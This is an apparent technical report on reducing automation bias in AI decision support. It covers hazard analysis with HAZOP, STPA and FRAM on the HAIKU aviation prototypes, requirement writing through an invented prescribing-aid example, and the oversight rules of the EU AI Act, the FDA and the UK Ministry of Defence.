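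For the ECG program, the interviewer might ask a cardiologist about a trace that the software had wrongly reported as atrial flutter. The cardiologist might say that the patient had a tremor, which can imitate flutter, and that normal waves before each beat were visible in one part of the recording. The designers would then know which part of the trace a general practitioner needs to see beside the diagnosis, and would have a realistic error to use in later tests.

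Simkute argues that explanations of AI output often fail because they do not match how experts reason, and proposes that designers adapt them to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. A team can do that only if it has learned how its experts decide under those conditions.

Experts cannot always describe cues that they use automatically, and knowing how a case ended can change what they remember about it. They know the work, but they have not learned to recognise the planned system's errors because it does not exist yet. Kirwan points out that today's pilots can compare an AI's suggestion with their own experience, while future pilots who have always worked with AI may have no such experience. Interviews with current experts could therefore make a system look safer than it will be for their successors.

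### Mock-ups that give some wrong answers

A mock-up can be a set of paper sketches, a few screens that respond to clicks, or a display on which a hidden person supplies the answers. Human-factors researchers call the last a "Wizard of Oz" test. The HAIKU project used one for a planned drone-traffic coordinator before it had any AI to test.

Before the system is built, the design team writes the advice that participants see, so it can include deliberate errors. The team chooses realistic cases, prepares correct advice for most of them, and bases the errors on ways the software is likely to fail. While participants work, the team records which evidence they open and whether they change their minds. Afterwards, it explains which advice was wrong and asks what they thought of it. A test with a handful of participants can expose a serious problem, but measuring how common the problem will be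 requires a formal trial with seeded errors later in the project.

Even a realistic simulation can give false reassurance. Five pilots took part in the first simulation of HAIKU's emergency assistant and 12 in the second, and 12 people took part in simulations of the airport adviser. Kirwan reports that participants in the trials of all three prototypes noticed errors, which usually came from mistakes in the assistant's database, although they had not been taught to recognise faulty behaviour. They knew the assistants were prototypes and so did not over-trust them.

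The trials show that pilots can catch fairly visible errors while helping to evaluate a prototype, but not how they would behave after a year with an approved product. In the 2023 mammography experiment, radiologists were told the AI was real, and its wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. Reading mammograms is very different from the pilots' task, so the way the system was described may not explain the difference in results. A team should still avoid telling participants that it expects them to find mistakes.

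### Hazard analysis with HAZOP

In hazard analysis, the team examines how the steps, cues and reactions it has collected could lead to harm. Stroeve and colleagues note that traditional techniques such as fault trees, first developed for physical components that break, have known limitations for software and human behaviour. Advice can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it and what else is happening. *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety* (Inge, Potiron and colleagues, 2025) describes IEC 63187, a draft standard for defence systems that similarly includes people in the design of the system instead of considering them only as possible causes of failure.

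A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured group discussion that began in the chemical industry. Engineers would take one section of a plant at a time and combine a property such as flow or pressure with a guide word such as "no" or "more". "No flow" would prompt them to ask what could block a pipe, what would happen next, and what would prevent harm. For decision support, the group works through the steps of the task instead:

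1. Choose one step and agree what should happen in it.
2. Apply each guide word to find ways in which the step could go differently.
3. Discard deviations that make no sense, and list the causes and consequences of the others.
4. Record existing safeguards, and decide who will deal with any gaps.

This illustrative table applies some guide words to the step where a controller reviews a new order from ISA. It does not record a HAIKU session.

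| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The controller does not review the change | A radio call takes up the ten seconds of blinking | The new order remains by default |
| Part of | The controller checks only the aircraft that moved | The display highlights only that aircraft | A conflict elsewhere in the order goes unnoticed |
| Other than | The controller reviews an old order | The display has lost its connection to ISA | The controller acts on outdated advice |
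| Late | The controller reviews the change after giving a clearance | Several aircraft need attention at once | The controller has to reverse the clearance |
| More | The controller spends too long checking | The explanation takes too long to read | A safe gap closes before the controller uses it |

All three HAIKU design teams held HAZOPs with pilots or controllers who had already used the prototypes in simulations and could draw on what had confused them. In the wider review process that Kirwan and colleagues describe, a human-factors specialist leads a group that includes the designer and at least one AI developer. Each analysis typically takes one to five days, plus preparation.

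The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its safety guidance that the success of a HAZOP depends on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge. It adds that HAZOP suits process hazards best and needs changes to cover other kinds. Menon and Rainer (2025), for example, have adapted the guide words to find ethical hazards. A team concerned with over-reliance could add "accepted without checking" and "accepted despite contrary evidence", which correspond to weak and strong automation bias. HAZOP also tends to consider one deviation at a time, so it can miss accidents caused by several small deviations together.

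### Tracing an unsafe action with STPA

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst looks for actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances, then works backwards to find why someone would take them. The central example for automation bias is a user accepting wrong advice.

The team first defines the loss it wants to prevent and the hazard that could lead to it. For ISA, the loss is a collision, and the hazard is that a departing aircraft and an arriving one come too close together at the runway.

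Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. The controller directs aircraft by issuing clearances and gets information about the aircraft from radar, radio, the view from the tower and the electronic display. ISA proposes an order. Airport managers influence the controller through staffing and procedures. The diagram also includes what the controller believes about the traffic and ISA, since people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are out of date.

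The team then uses STPA to identify when each action would be unsafe. Someone might fail to act when action is necessary, act when it is dangerous, act too early or too late, or continue for the wrong length of time. "User accepts wrong advice" is too vague to analyse, so the team rewrites it as "the controller clears an aircraft for take-off in the order ISA proposed when the next arrival is too close". A controller who checks good advice for too long may also give the clearance after the gap has closed, so a safeguard that slows the decision could create a new hazard.

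Finally, the team asks what could lead a competent controller to take the unsafe action. Each row below begins with a mistaken belief.

| What the controller believes | How the belief could arise | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The order on the display is current | The connection has failed and the display no longer updates | A clear indication of whether the connection works |
| The order includes all the traffic | A flight-school aircraft has arrived unannounced, and ISA has not placed it in the order | A function that adds it to the order when the controller creates its entry by hand |
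| The order has not changed | The controller missed the arrow, and the blinking has stopped | A mark that stays until the controller responds |
| A colleague has already checked the order | The controller has just taken over the position | A short briefing on ISA in the handover checklist |
| ISA has allowed for the arrival's speed | ISA has been right for months, so the controller discounts the radar | The aircraft's current speed and distance beside the proposal |

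The connection failure, the unannounced aircraft and the handover, along with the remedies in those rows, come from an analysis by Kirwan and colleagues. They used SHELL, a simpler framework that examines procedures, equipment, surroundings and people in turn. Adding the beliefs makes the differences between the causes clearer. For example, a better connection indicator would not help a controller who has seen the contrary evidence on the radar but trusts ISA more.

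Some causes involve no mistaken belief. For example, a controller may suspect that the advice is wrong but have no time to check it. The team then has to look further up the diagram, at staffing or the amount of traffic. The team should also trace why the advice was wrong. ISA's developers trained the model that predicts landing times on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic at Alicante. Approaches that were rare in those simulations are an obvious place to look for errors.

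STPA produces a thorough list of causes but does not estimate how often each will occur. For example, it does not predict when, if ever, someone will come to believe that ISA has allowed for the aircraft's speed.

### Combining small variations with FRAM

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts with work that goes well. Kirwan summarises its premises as being that things usually go right and that real work often differs greatly from what designers imagine.

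The team lists the functions that make up the work, such as predicting a landing time, monitoring an approach or handing over to a colleague. For each function, it describes the input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and time available. It links each output to the functions that depend on it, then asks how each function normally varies and what happens when several vary together.

In the tower, an aircraft might approach slightly faster than usual while a radio call runs a few seconds long and one controller is taking over from another. None of these is a failure, but together they could mean that ISA changes the order, the outgoing controller misses the change, and the incoming controller assumes a colleague approved it. A HAZOP might record all three variations in separate rows without connecting them.

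FRAM needs detailed knowledge of everyday work, which is another reason to begin with observation. Its diagrams can grow large, and they don't show which combinations matter most. If nobody uses the system yet, the team also has to guess how people will vary their use of it. A team with only a few days would probably do better to start with HAZOP, which Kirwan considers less structured but comparatively agile.

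The HAIKU teams found the wider review process useful and changed their designs because of it, but these are the opinions of people who took part, and there was no comparison group. ISA has not entered service, so nobody can yet compare the failures the analysts predicted with those that occur in real traffic.

### Can users report their own bias?

Many of these methods rely on what users say, but people are poor at recognising their own over-reliance. Stein argues that when reviewers routinely see AI output before they form a view, their way of reviewing changes gradually and they find the change hard to notice. People who say they are vigilant may still follow a confident prompt. Asking users how sure they feel does not solve the problem, since the pathology experiment suggested that advice can raise their confidence too. Mancuso and colleagues found that studies of control rooms typically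 assess trust with questionnaires and interviews, which makes them vulnerable to the same problem.

The objection applies strongly to questions such as "do you check the advice?" but much less to interviews about workload, targets and blame, which users know from daily experience. To find out whether people check, the team should observe what they do. It can record whether a controller looked at the radar before giving a clearance, then ask why in the interview.

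### Kirwan's two missing inputs

Kirwan's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that analysts can use HAZOP, STPA and FRAM on systems that combine people and AI, but argues that they lack some of what these methods need, including a good model of how the AI will fail. Engineers know types of failure, such as biased data and unusual cases that the training did not cover, but they cannot yet say when each is likely for a particular model, its data and the setting where people use it.

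Analysts also lack a model of how people and AI fail together. Kirwan calls complacency a catch-all term and says nobody can predict from a design when it will occur. A HAZOP team can list "complacency" as a cause in almost any row of its worksheet without learning which of two designs would produce more of it. This makes certification difficult, because a regulator may know that the AI can fail and that users are likely to become complacent, but not how often the two will happen together.

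Hazard analysis is still useful despite this criticism. Analysts did not need a model of complacency to find that ISA's display cannot distinguish agreement from inattention, and the designers can correct this flaw whatever the error rate. The missing models matter more when a team has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or which of two expensive safeguards to build.

Kirwan suggests studying people and AI together in simulations that last months instead of days or weeks. Shorter simulations may contain too few errors to study. Suppose ISA proposed 40 changes in a shift and 1% of them were wrong. A simulation lasting one shift would have about a one-in-three chance of containing any error at all. The team could plant more errors, but participants who met several in a day would soon learn to check everything. Over 60 shifts, each controller would receive 2,400 proposals, about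 24 of them wrong, with long runs of good advice between errors. The team could see whether checks became shorter, how controllers behaved after catching an error, and whether two versions of the display led to different habits.

Such a study would be expensive because it would take licensed controllers away from their normal work for months. The participants would still know that no real aircraft were at risk. The study would also reveal little about very rare failures. If only one proposal in 10,000 were wrong, a controller would probably complete all 60 shifts without seeing an error.

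## Turning findings and legal duties into requirements

Hazard analysis gives the team a list of unsafe actions, their causes and some possible safeguards. Developers can't build anything from an entry such as "the controller assumes that a colleague has checked", and testers can't tell from it when the problem is solved. The team therefore has to turn each finding into user requirements. Laws and official policies are another source of requirements, but they cover so many kinds of system that applying them to one takes further work.

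### What a usable requirement contains

A team worried about over-reliance might write "users shall not over-trust the system". This states a goal without specifying what developers should build, which users it covers, what advice they receive or how much over-reliance is acceptable. Testers could ask people how much they trust the system, but the answers would reveal little about what they do with its advice.

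A usable requirement connects five things:

- an observed behaviour, such as accepting a dose without looking at a test result
- the condition under which people behave that way
- a system property that would change the condition
- a measurable limit on how often the behaviour may still occur
- a test that shows whether users stay within the limit

Each step from research finding to software feature should be traceable to the one before it. A developer who asks why a number has to appear on a screen should be able to follow the links back to something a researcher saw a doctor do. If the team later finds that the researcher misread the situation, it can use the same links to find every feature based on the mistake.

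The limit is often the hardest part to write. The Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024) warns staff who buy equipment for the UK armed forces that measurable criteria for human performance can be difficult to define. A team may be tempted to specify only the system property, which is easy to check, and hope that people's behaviour follows.

### An invented example: a prescribing aid

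This example and all its numbers are invented. A hospital plans to introduce software that suggests drug doses. Each doctor receives 40 suggestions a shift, two of which (5%) are wrong. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a drug given at the standard dose can build up to a harmful level in a patient whose kidneys work poorly. For simplicity, this example assumes that every wrong suggestion is a standard dose that is too high for such a patient.

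In a trial of a mock-up, the team notices that doctors skip the kidney result because it is on another screen. The doctors accept 60% of the wrong doses, so an average of 1.2 errors pass per shift. If they accepted 10%, the average would be 0.2, or one error every five shifts. The hospital decides it can tolerate no more than this rate.

| Part of the requirement | In the example | What it follows from |
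|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Doctors accept doses without opening the kidney result | The trial of the mock-up |
| Condition | The kidneys clear the drug, and the result is on another screen | What the doctors were doing when they skipped it |
| System property | The result appears beside the suggested dose | The condition the team wants to remove |
| Measurable limit | Doctors accept at most 10% of wrong doses | The number of errors the hospital will tolerate |
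| Test | Doctors work through a simulated shift that contains seeded errors | The limit, and the conditions of a real shift |

From this chain the team writes two requirements:

- **Display requirement.** When the aid suggests a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, the same screen shall show the patient's latest kidney result and its date. If the hospital has no result from the past 48 hours, the screen shall display a warning.
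- **Performance requirement.** Under the workload and interruptions of a normal shift, doctors shall accept at most 10% of wrong doses.

Testers can check the display requirement without any doctors. They try every relevant drug with a recent result, an old result and no result, and the software has to pass every time. Checking the performance requirement takes longer because it needs doctors, realistic work and enough seeded errors to rule out luck.

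The performance requirement states what doctors have to achieve but not what the developers should change, so the team also needs the display requirement. With the display requirement alone, the developers could put the kidney result on the screen in small grey type and declare the work finished.

Suppose the new screen passes its check but doctors still accept 40% of the wrong doses. Then the distance to the kidney result was only part of the problem. Some doctors may not notice the result, while others may see it and defer to the aid anyway. The team has to watch and interview the doctors again before it writes another display requirement.

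### Choosing what to measure

The performance requirement counts only what doctors do with wrong dose suggestions, because broader measures can hide over-reliance. Suppose the hospital instead required 97% of final doses to be correct. Doctors who accept every right suggestion and 60% of the wrong ones end a 40-dose shift with 1.2 errors, so they would just meet that requirement without any change to the screen.

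The rate at which users agree with the system is also a poor measure of whether they are judging for themselves. An external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which cites the figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), notes that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers are exercising their own judgement.

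In the prescribing example, the agreement rate alone can't show whether a doctor catches the aid's errors. A doctor who accepts all 38 right doses and rejects both wrong ones makes no mistakes and agrees with the aid 95% of the time. A doctor who accepts both wrong doses and rejects two right ones has the same agreement rate but catches none of the aid's errors.

Doctors could also meet the 10% limit by rejecting almost every suggestion. The team therefore limits how often they reject correct doses, for instance to 5%, or 1.9 per shift. It might also limit the extra time per suggestion to five seconds, or a little over three minutes a shift. Doctors may still dislike a design that meets all these limits.

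The hospital's real aim is to let through no more than 0.2 errors per shift, so the 10% limit on the share of wrong doses that doctors accept will change if a software update changes the aid's error rate.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Wrong doses per shift | Highest acceptable share of wrong doses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5% |
| 5% | 2 | 10% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 100% |

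Relaxing the limit as soon as the software improves would be risky, since people may check less when they meet fewer errors. If an update reduced the error rate to 2% but doctors went back to accepting 60% of wrong doses, 0.48 errors would pass per shift, more than twice what the hospital allows. The team should repeat the test after the update.

The hospital decides how much harm to tolerate, but it can use existing performance as a starting point. One option in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is to require a new system to perform, overall, at least as well as what it replaces. If doctors without the aid made 0.5 dosing errors per shift, this rule would allow them to accept up to 25% of the aid's wrong doses.

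An overall comparison can still hide a change in who is harmed. Unaided doctors' 0.5 errors might affect all kinds of patients, while the errors that get through with the aid might all affect patients with poor kidney function. A separate limit for those patients would prevent the hospital from improving its average at their expense.

### Kirwan's requirements for aviation

A team can take some of its requirements from published sets. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists 165 for AI that works with pilots and air traffic controllers. He drew on seven decades of human-factors research, existing design rules and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). His set shares 51 requirements with EASA's guidance. It is much larger partly because it also covers matters such as staffing and staff well-being, which can affect whether people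 notice an AI's errors.

Kirwan links the set's eight areas to technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from first idea to operational use, but leaves some of the timing to the team's judgement.

| Area | Requirements | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | From the first concept onwards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | First concept, when the team decides who is in charge |
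| Sense-making (understanding what is happening, and why the AI gives its advice) | 44 | First concept and early prototypes |
| Communication | 21 | Early prototypes |
| Teamworking | 11 | Early prototypes |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Full prototypes in realistic simulations |
| Competencies and training | 18 | Preparation for service |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Preparation for service |

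These figures come from Kirwan's detailed list and add up to 167, two more than the total he gives. The discrepancy does not affect how a team would use the set.

Several items bear directly on over-reliance. They ask whether:

- users receive advice early enough to weigh it before they act
- users can ask for an estimate of how uncertain the advice is
- users can see the data that the AI ignored as well as the data it used
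- training covers the ways the AI fails and how to verify its results
- users have seen wrong advice in a simulator
- enough displays bypass the AI for users to verify the true state of the system independently

The last item resembles the display requirement in the prescribing example, because a laboratory kidney result is evidence from a source other than the aid.

Teams answer each question with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and give a reason. The published examples contain no numerical limits, so a team still has to turn them into testable requirements. For example, one question is about the time users have to weigh advice. The airport assistant ISA puts its proposed order into effect after a short time if the controller does nothing. A team can't judge whether that time is long enough until it decides what controllers must do in it. It could require them to spot at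 least 90% of unsafe changes before the new order takes effect, while handling normal traffic.

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the HAIKU project applied the requirements to its three prototypes, typically spending a full day with each design team. The review of the assistant that helps startled pilots raised 27 issues for the designers to consider or test in a second round of simulations. Some concerned whether pilots could tell that the assistant was on, whether it might interfere with other alerts in an emergency, and whether pilots could stay aware of the wider situation while it directed them to particular instruments.

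The review made the designers think about problems they could still correct, which is the purpose of an early checklist. But a count of issues does not show that the changes made pilots less likely to accept wrong advice. Showing that would have required seeding errors in both the old and new designs and comparing how often pilots accepted them.

The answers about over-trust are the weakest part of the exercise. One question covers both whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is "yes", but nobody had taught the participants to recognise faulty behaviour, so the answer to the second part should have been "no".

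Splitting the entry in two would correct the record, but the evidence for the first half would still be weak because the participants knew they were using prototypes. A crew using an approved product would have less reason to be suspicious. A requirement therefore has to state the conditions under which it applies. For example, a one-day trial of a prototype cannot support the claim that "users with six months' experience of the released system accept at most 10% of wrong advice".

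Another entry, on whether people can detect the AI's errors and step in, is also answered "yes", but the errors participants noticed usually came from the assistant's database. Kirwan expects developers to remove most such mistakes before release, and he reports that no errors from unusual situations outside the AI's training had arisen so far. The trials therefore tested people mainly on errors they should rarely meet in service. A better requirement would specify the kinds of error likely to remain, based on the hazard analysis.

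### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) call it the first rule of EU law they know of that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

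Providers have more time to prepare than the original law gave them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The main dispute is whether a provider only has to tell people about automation bias or has to take measures that make over-reliance less likely. On the narrower reading, the maker of the prescribing aid could add a paragraph to the manual and leave the kidney result on another screen. On the broader reading, leaving the result there would be a problem however clear the manual was.

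The wording supports the narrow reading, since the provision mentions awareness but not reducing the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that many providers may offer only a simple notice. They prefer the broader reading because Article 14 also requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. If people know about the bias and still accept wrong advice, oversight has not been effective. But they also criticise the Act for covering only awareness, which suggests that they do not consider the broader reading secure.

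Psychological evidence gives some support to the broader reading as a matter of policy, though it can't settle what the law means. Training and instructions have had mixed results in reducing automation bias, and in the flight simulation where training helped, participants were also encouraged to verify the system. It is therefore hard to assume that a notice would be enough.

Lawmakers also have reasons to hesitate before requiring more. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the science of automation bias in high-risk AI as uncertain, and a measure that works in one setting may fail in another. Providers might also protect themselves by encouraging users to doubt everything. Users would then reject good advice, which would harm the organisation using the system and could harm the people affected by its decisions. A second limit, like the one on rejecting right doses, would make this overcorrection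 visible.

### Dividing the duty between provider and user organisation

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes, including workload and staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make staff aware of the bias, insofar as deployers control its causes. They present this as a plausible interpretation, not settled law.

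The maker and the hospital can divide the work more clearly if the instructions state the test conditions. If doctors met the 10% limit with 40 suggestions a shift, a hospital that gives them 80 has no evidence that they would still meet it. The maker could state the tested workload, and the hospital could accept a requirement to stay within it or repeat the test.

It may be difficult to prove that automation bias caused an error. A doctor who accepts one wrong dose may have been tired, or may independently have reached the same answer. Laux and Ruschemeier note that evidence of a psychological bias usually requires many decisions, and that re-creating the work as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could review what users knew about the bias or check time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions.

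A team can prepare for this by adding a record-keeping requirement. The prescribing aid could store each suggestion, the kidney result on the screen at the time, the doctor's final dose, and the time between the suggestion and the final dose. These records would show whether the evidence was available and how long the doctor had to use it, though they would not prove what the doctor was thinking.

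Some tasks lack an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers a result unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If three of ten women and four of ten men receive interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result counts as unfair. A human reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. A limit on how often reviewers accept "wrong" recommendations would therefore mean little unless it specified whose definition of wrong to use.

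Providers can also conclude that Article 14 does not apply to them. Article 6(3) lets them assess for themselves whether a listed use poses no significant risk. One ground covers software not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely on such software whatever its makers intended. They propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

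Human sign-off may not satisfy data-protection law. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it is decisively based on a computer's output, even when a person formally has the power to decide. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions that the General Data Protection Regulation restricts. Evidence that its staff reject wrong scores would help the bank more than a signature on each file.

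Technical standards could make the duty more precise. In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier noted that the standards meant to explain the Act in detail were still being drafted. They proposed that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duties could change with the evidence. They suggested that the "gold standard" might be to test every oversight arrangement experimentally, but doubted that lawmakers would impose such a burden, so they offered a checklist of causes and remedies instead.

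A checklist would be cheaper than an experiment, but HAIKU's answers show how easily a team can record "yes" on weak evidence. One compromise would be to use a checklist for every high-risk system and also require an experiment where accepting a system's error could cause serious harm.

### Requirements for the organisation

The EDPS paper examines why human oversight so often fails in practice, and much of its advice concerns the organisation around the software. The EDPS states that the paper is not a legal interpretation. The paper builds on work by Sterz and colleagues, who set four conditions for effective oversight: users need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit their role.

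A software test can confirm that a program lets users change its results but miss whether they are free to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above, and advisers also had too much work and too little guidance.

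Targets can have a similar effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported to identify apparent overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but management rewarded the number of notices issued more than their accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

The hospital in the invented example could turn the four conditions into requirements of its own.

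| Condition | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to intervene | Changing a dose shall take no more than one step beyond accepting it | Count the steps |
| Information | The screen shall show the kidney result beside the dose | Inspect the screen for every relevant drug |
| Authority | Doctors shall be able to change a dose without a manager's approval | Review hospital rules, and interview doctors who changed doses |
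| Fitting intentions | No staff target shall reward doctors for accepting suggestions or penalise the time they spend checking | Review the targets, and ask doctors which ones affect their work |

The interviews are needed because written rules may differ from what managers tell people to do. For training, the EDPS recommends showing users examples of system failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Course attendance is easy to record but doesn't show whether the training worked. A better test is to show doctors new incorrect dose recommendations some weeks later and see whether they reject them.

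### Clinical decision support in the United States

US law addresses the problem through its definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from that definition, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out the ECG program. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations.

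The makers of the prescribing aid could argue this more easily if it showed the kidney result beside the dose. But the condition concerns whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, and doctors who can may still not look. Software outside the device rules also avoids FDA review, where its makers might have to produce evidence about how people use it. Hospitals that buy this software may therefore need to set their own performance requirement.

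In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason for caution about software that gives a single answer or supports urgent decisions. Under a January 2026 revision, the agency intends not to enforce device requirements for some software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Makers of this software do not have to invent alternatives that no doctor would choose. But because users see only one answer, it becomes more important that they can check its basis.

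### UK defence policy

The UK Ministry of Defence has two relevant policies, which it calls Joint Service Publications (JSPs). JSP 912 covers human factors in all defence purchasing, and JSP 936 covers AI.

JSP 912 provides a way to keep requirements traceable through a long project. Staff first write user requirements, which describe what people need to contribute to a military capability. They then derive system requirements with measures of performance from these, and the system requirements go to potential suppliers. The Ministry of Defence supplies generic versions of both in a separate standard, and staff should adapt them to the project. In the prescribing example, "doctors shall be able to check a dose against the patient's condition" would be a user requirement, and displaying the kidney result would be a system requirement derived from it.

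Every programme must carry out at least some early human-factors analysis. Teams study accidents and near misses with the current equipment, as well as its good features, which a new design might otherwise lose. They keep a register of risks and issues in which each entry has a number, a source, an owner, a priority, a plan and a status. An entry for the skipped kidney result would stay open until someone showed that the new screen had solved the problem.

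According to the Ministry of Defence, neglecting the human part of a system can lead to accidents, higher training costs, delays and expensive redesign. These are plausible reasons to start human-factors work early, but they do not show how much it saves. To measure that, researchers would need to compare projects that did the work with similar projects that did not. They would also need to account for funding and management, since a well-run project may be more likely both to include human-factors specialists and to succeed for other reasons.

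JSP 912 and its supporting standard do not specifically address AI. JSP 936, from November 2024, adds that AI project teams must identify users and their needs, write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in development and testing. Users here include maintainers and people affected by the system. The Ministry of Defence also requires user involvement in testing after developers retrain an AI system. This matters for over-reliance because a new model may make different mistakes from the ones people have learned to catch.

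Performance targets for the AI must be clear, and teams must demonstrate that it meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. JSP 936 leaves the numbers to each project, so "acceptance criteria" could still mean a limit on accepted errors or merely a satisfactory score on a questionnaire. The Ministry of Defence describes the policy as in many ways an ideal end state, because many supporting tools are still in development. Projects that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

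The same policy requires teams to analyse which functions they give to people and which to AI in every mode of operation. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them, and explain how the design supports their role in keeping the system safe. One such division went unexamined in the prescribing example, where the software proposes a dose and the doctor has to find any mistake.

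## Dividing the work between person and system

The team behind the prescribing aid could have divided the work differently. The software could have gathered the patient's results and left the dose to the doctor, or it could have given a warning only when the doctor entered a dose that looked unsafe. A team has to settle who gathers the evidence, who proposes an action, who decides, and what happens if the person does nothing. These choices affect which mistakes over-reliance can cause. Doctors who receive only warnings can't accept a wrong proposal, for example, but they may assume a dose is safe because no warning appeared.

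Teams often automate whatever they can and give people the rest, which human-factors researchers call the left-over principle. People then have to watch the automation and step in when it fails, whether or not they can do this well. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* traces the criticism to a 1983 article by Bainbridge. She pointed out that monitoring can be exhausting, and that operators of automated systems may need more training than before to be ready for rare emergencies.

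### Levels of automation

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts partnerships between people and AI into six levels. The table gives the levels as Kirwan reports them, with examples from the HAIKU project. The last column shows how users might over-rely on the AI at each level, and is not part of EASA's scale.

| Level | Division of work | HAIKU example | Likely form of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
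| 1A | Machine learning supports the person's work | Airport support tool (1A/1B) | Assuming that the output covers everything important |
| 1B | An assistant supports the person's thinking, much like advanced automation today | The same tool | Following advice without looking at the evidence |
| 2A | The AI completes tasks for the person under a fixed division of work | ISA, the control-tower assistant | Letting a change go through without reviewing it |
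| 2B | The AI takes initiative, shares tasks and negotiates with the person | The adviser on alternative airports (2A/2B) | Giving way when the AI disagrees |
| 3A | The AI runs the operation, and the person can intervene | The planned drone-traffic coordinator | Ceasing to watch, or stepping in too late |
| 3B | The AI runs everything, and the person cannot intervene | None | The organisation trusts the AI too much when it removes the person |

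A system's EASA level doesn't show what happens if the user does nothing. Level 2A covers AI that completes tasks "as demanded by the operator", and ISA belongs there because it gives advice. But ISA's changes to the sequence also take effect if the user does nothing. On an older ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. ISA's changes fit level 6.

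Even Sheridan's scale gives a system one number, though it may automate only some parts of a decision. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) describes a finer approach that rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an option and carrying it out. ISA automates the first two stages and chooses a sequence subject to veto, but the controller still carries it out by clearing each aircraft. A team that rates its design this way can see at which stages a person could catch a wrong output.

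### Billings's principles

In the 1990s Billings, writing for NASA, set out principles of human-centred automation after a series of accidents in aircraft with new computerised cockpits. Kirwan lists nine main principles from this work. The table pairs each with a reliance problem it could help a team find.

| Principle | Reliance problem |
|---|---|
| The human must be in command | Users follow advice they doubt because they can't freely override it |
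| The human must be involved | People who only watch stop checking |
| The human must be informed | Users have no evidence that could contradict the advice |
| The human must be able to monitor the automation | A failed data connection looks like normal operation |
| Automation must be predictable | Users can't tell an odd output from a normal one |
| Automation must be able to monitor the human | Nobody notices that the user has stopped paying attention |
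| Each part of the system must know the others' intent | The software treats a distracted user's silence as agreement |
| Automate only with good reason | The user keeps a monitoring job that people do badly |
| Automation must be simple to learn and operate | Users forget which mode the system is in |

Billings also wrote that automation should not fail silently. If a warning system has stopped working, its silence looks the same as an all-clear, which can lead to omission errors.

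Kirwan considers some of the principles hard to meet with AI, because its behaviour may be unpredictable and users may not be able to infer its aims. The principles also don't specify how much involvement is enough, so a team has to decide. Too much can be unsafe, since a pilot who had to approve every small correction by the autopilot would be too busy to fly safely.

### What happens if the person does nothing

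With ISA's current default, a controller who is busy on the radio accepts a new sequence by doing nothing. If the design required active acceptance, the old sequence would stay in force until the controller approved the new one.

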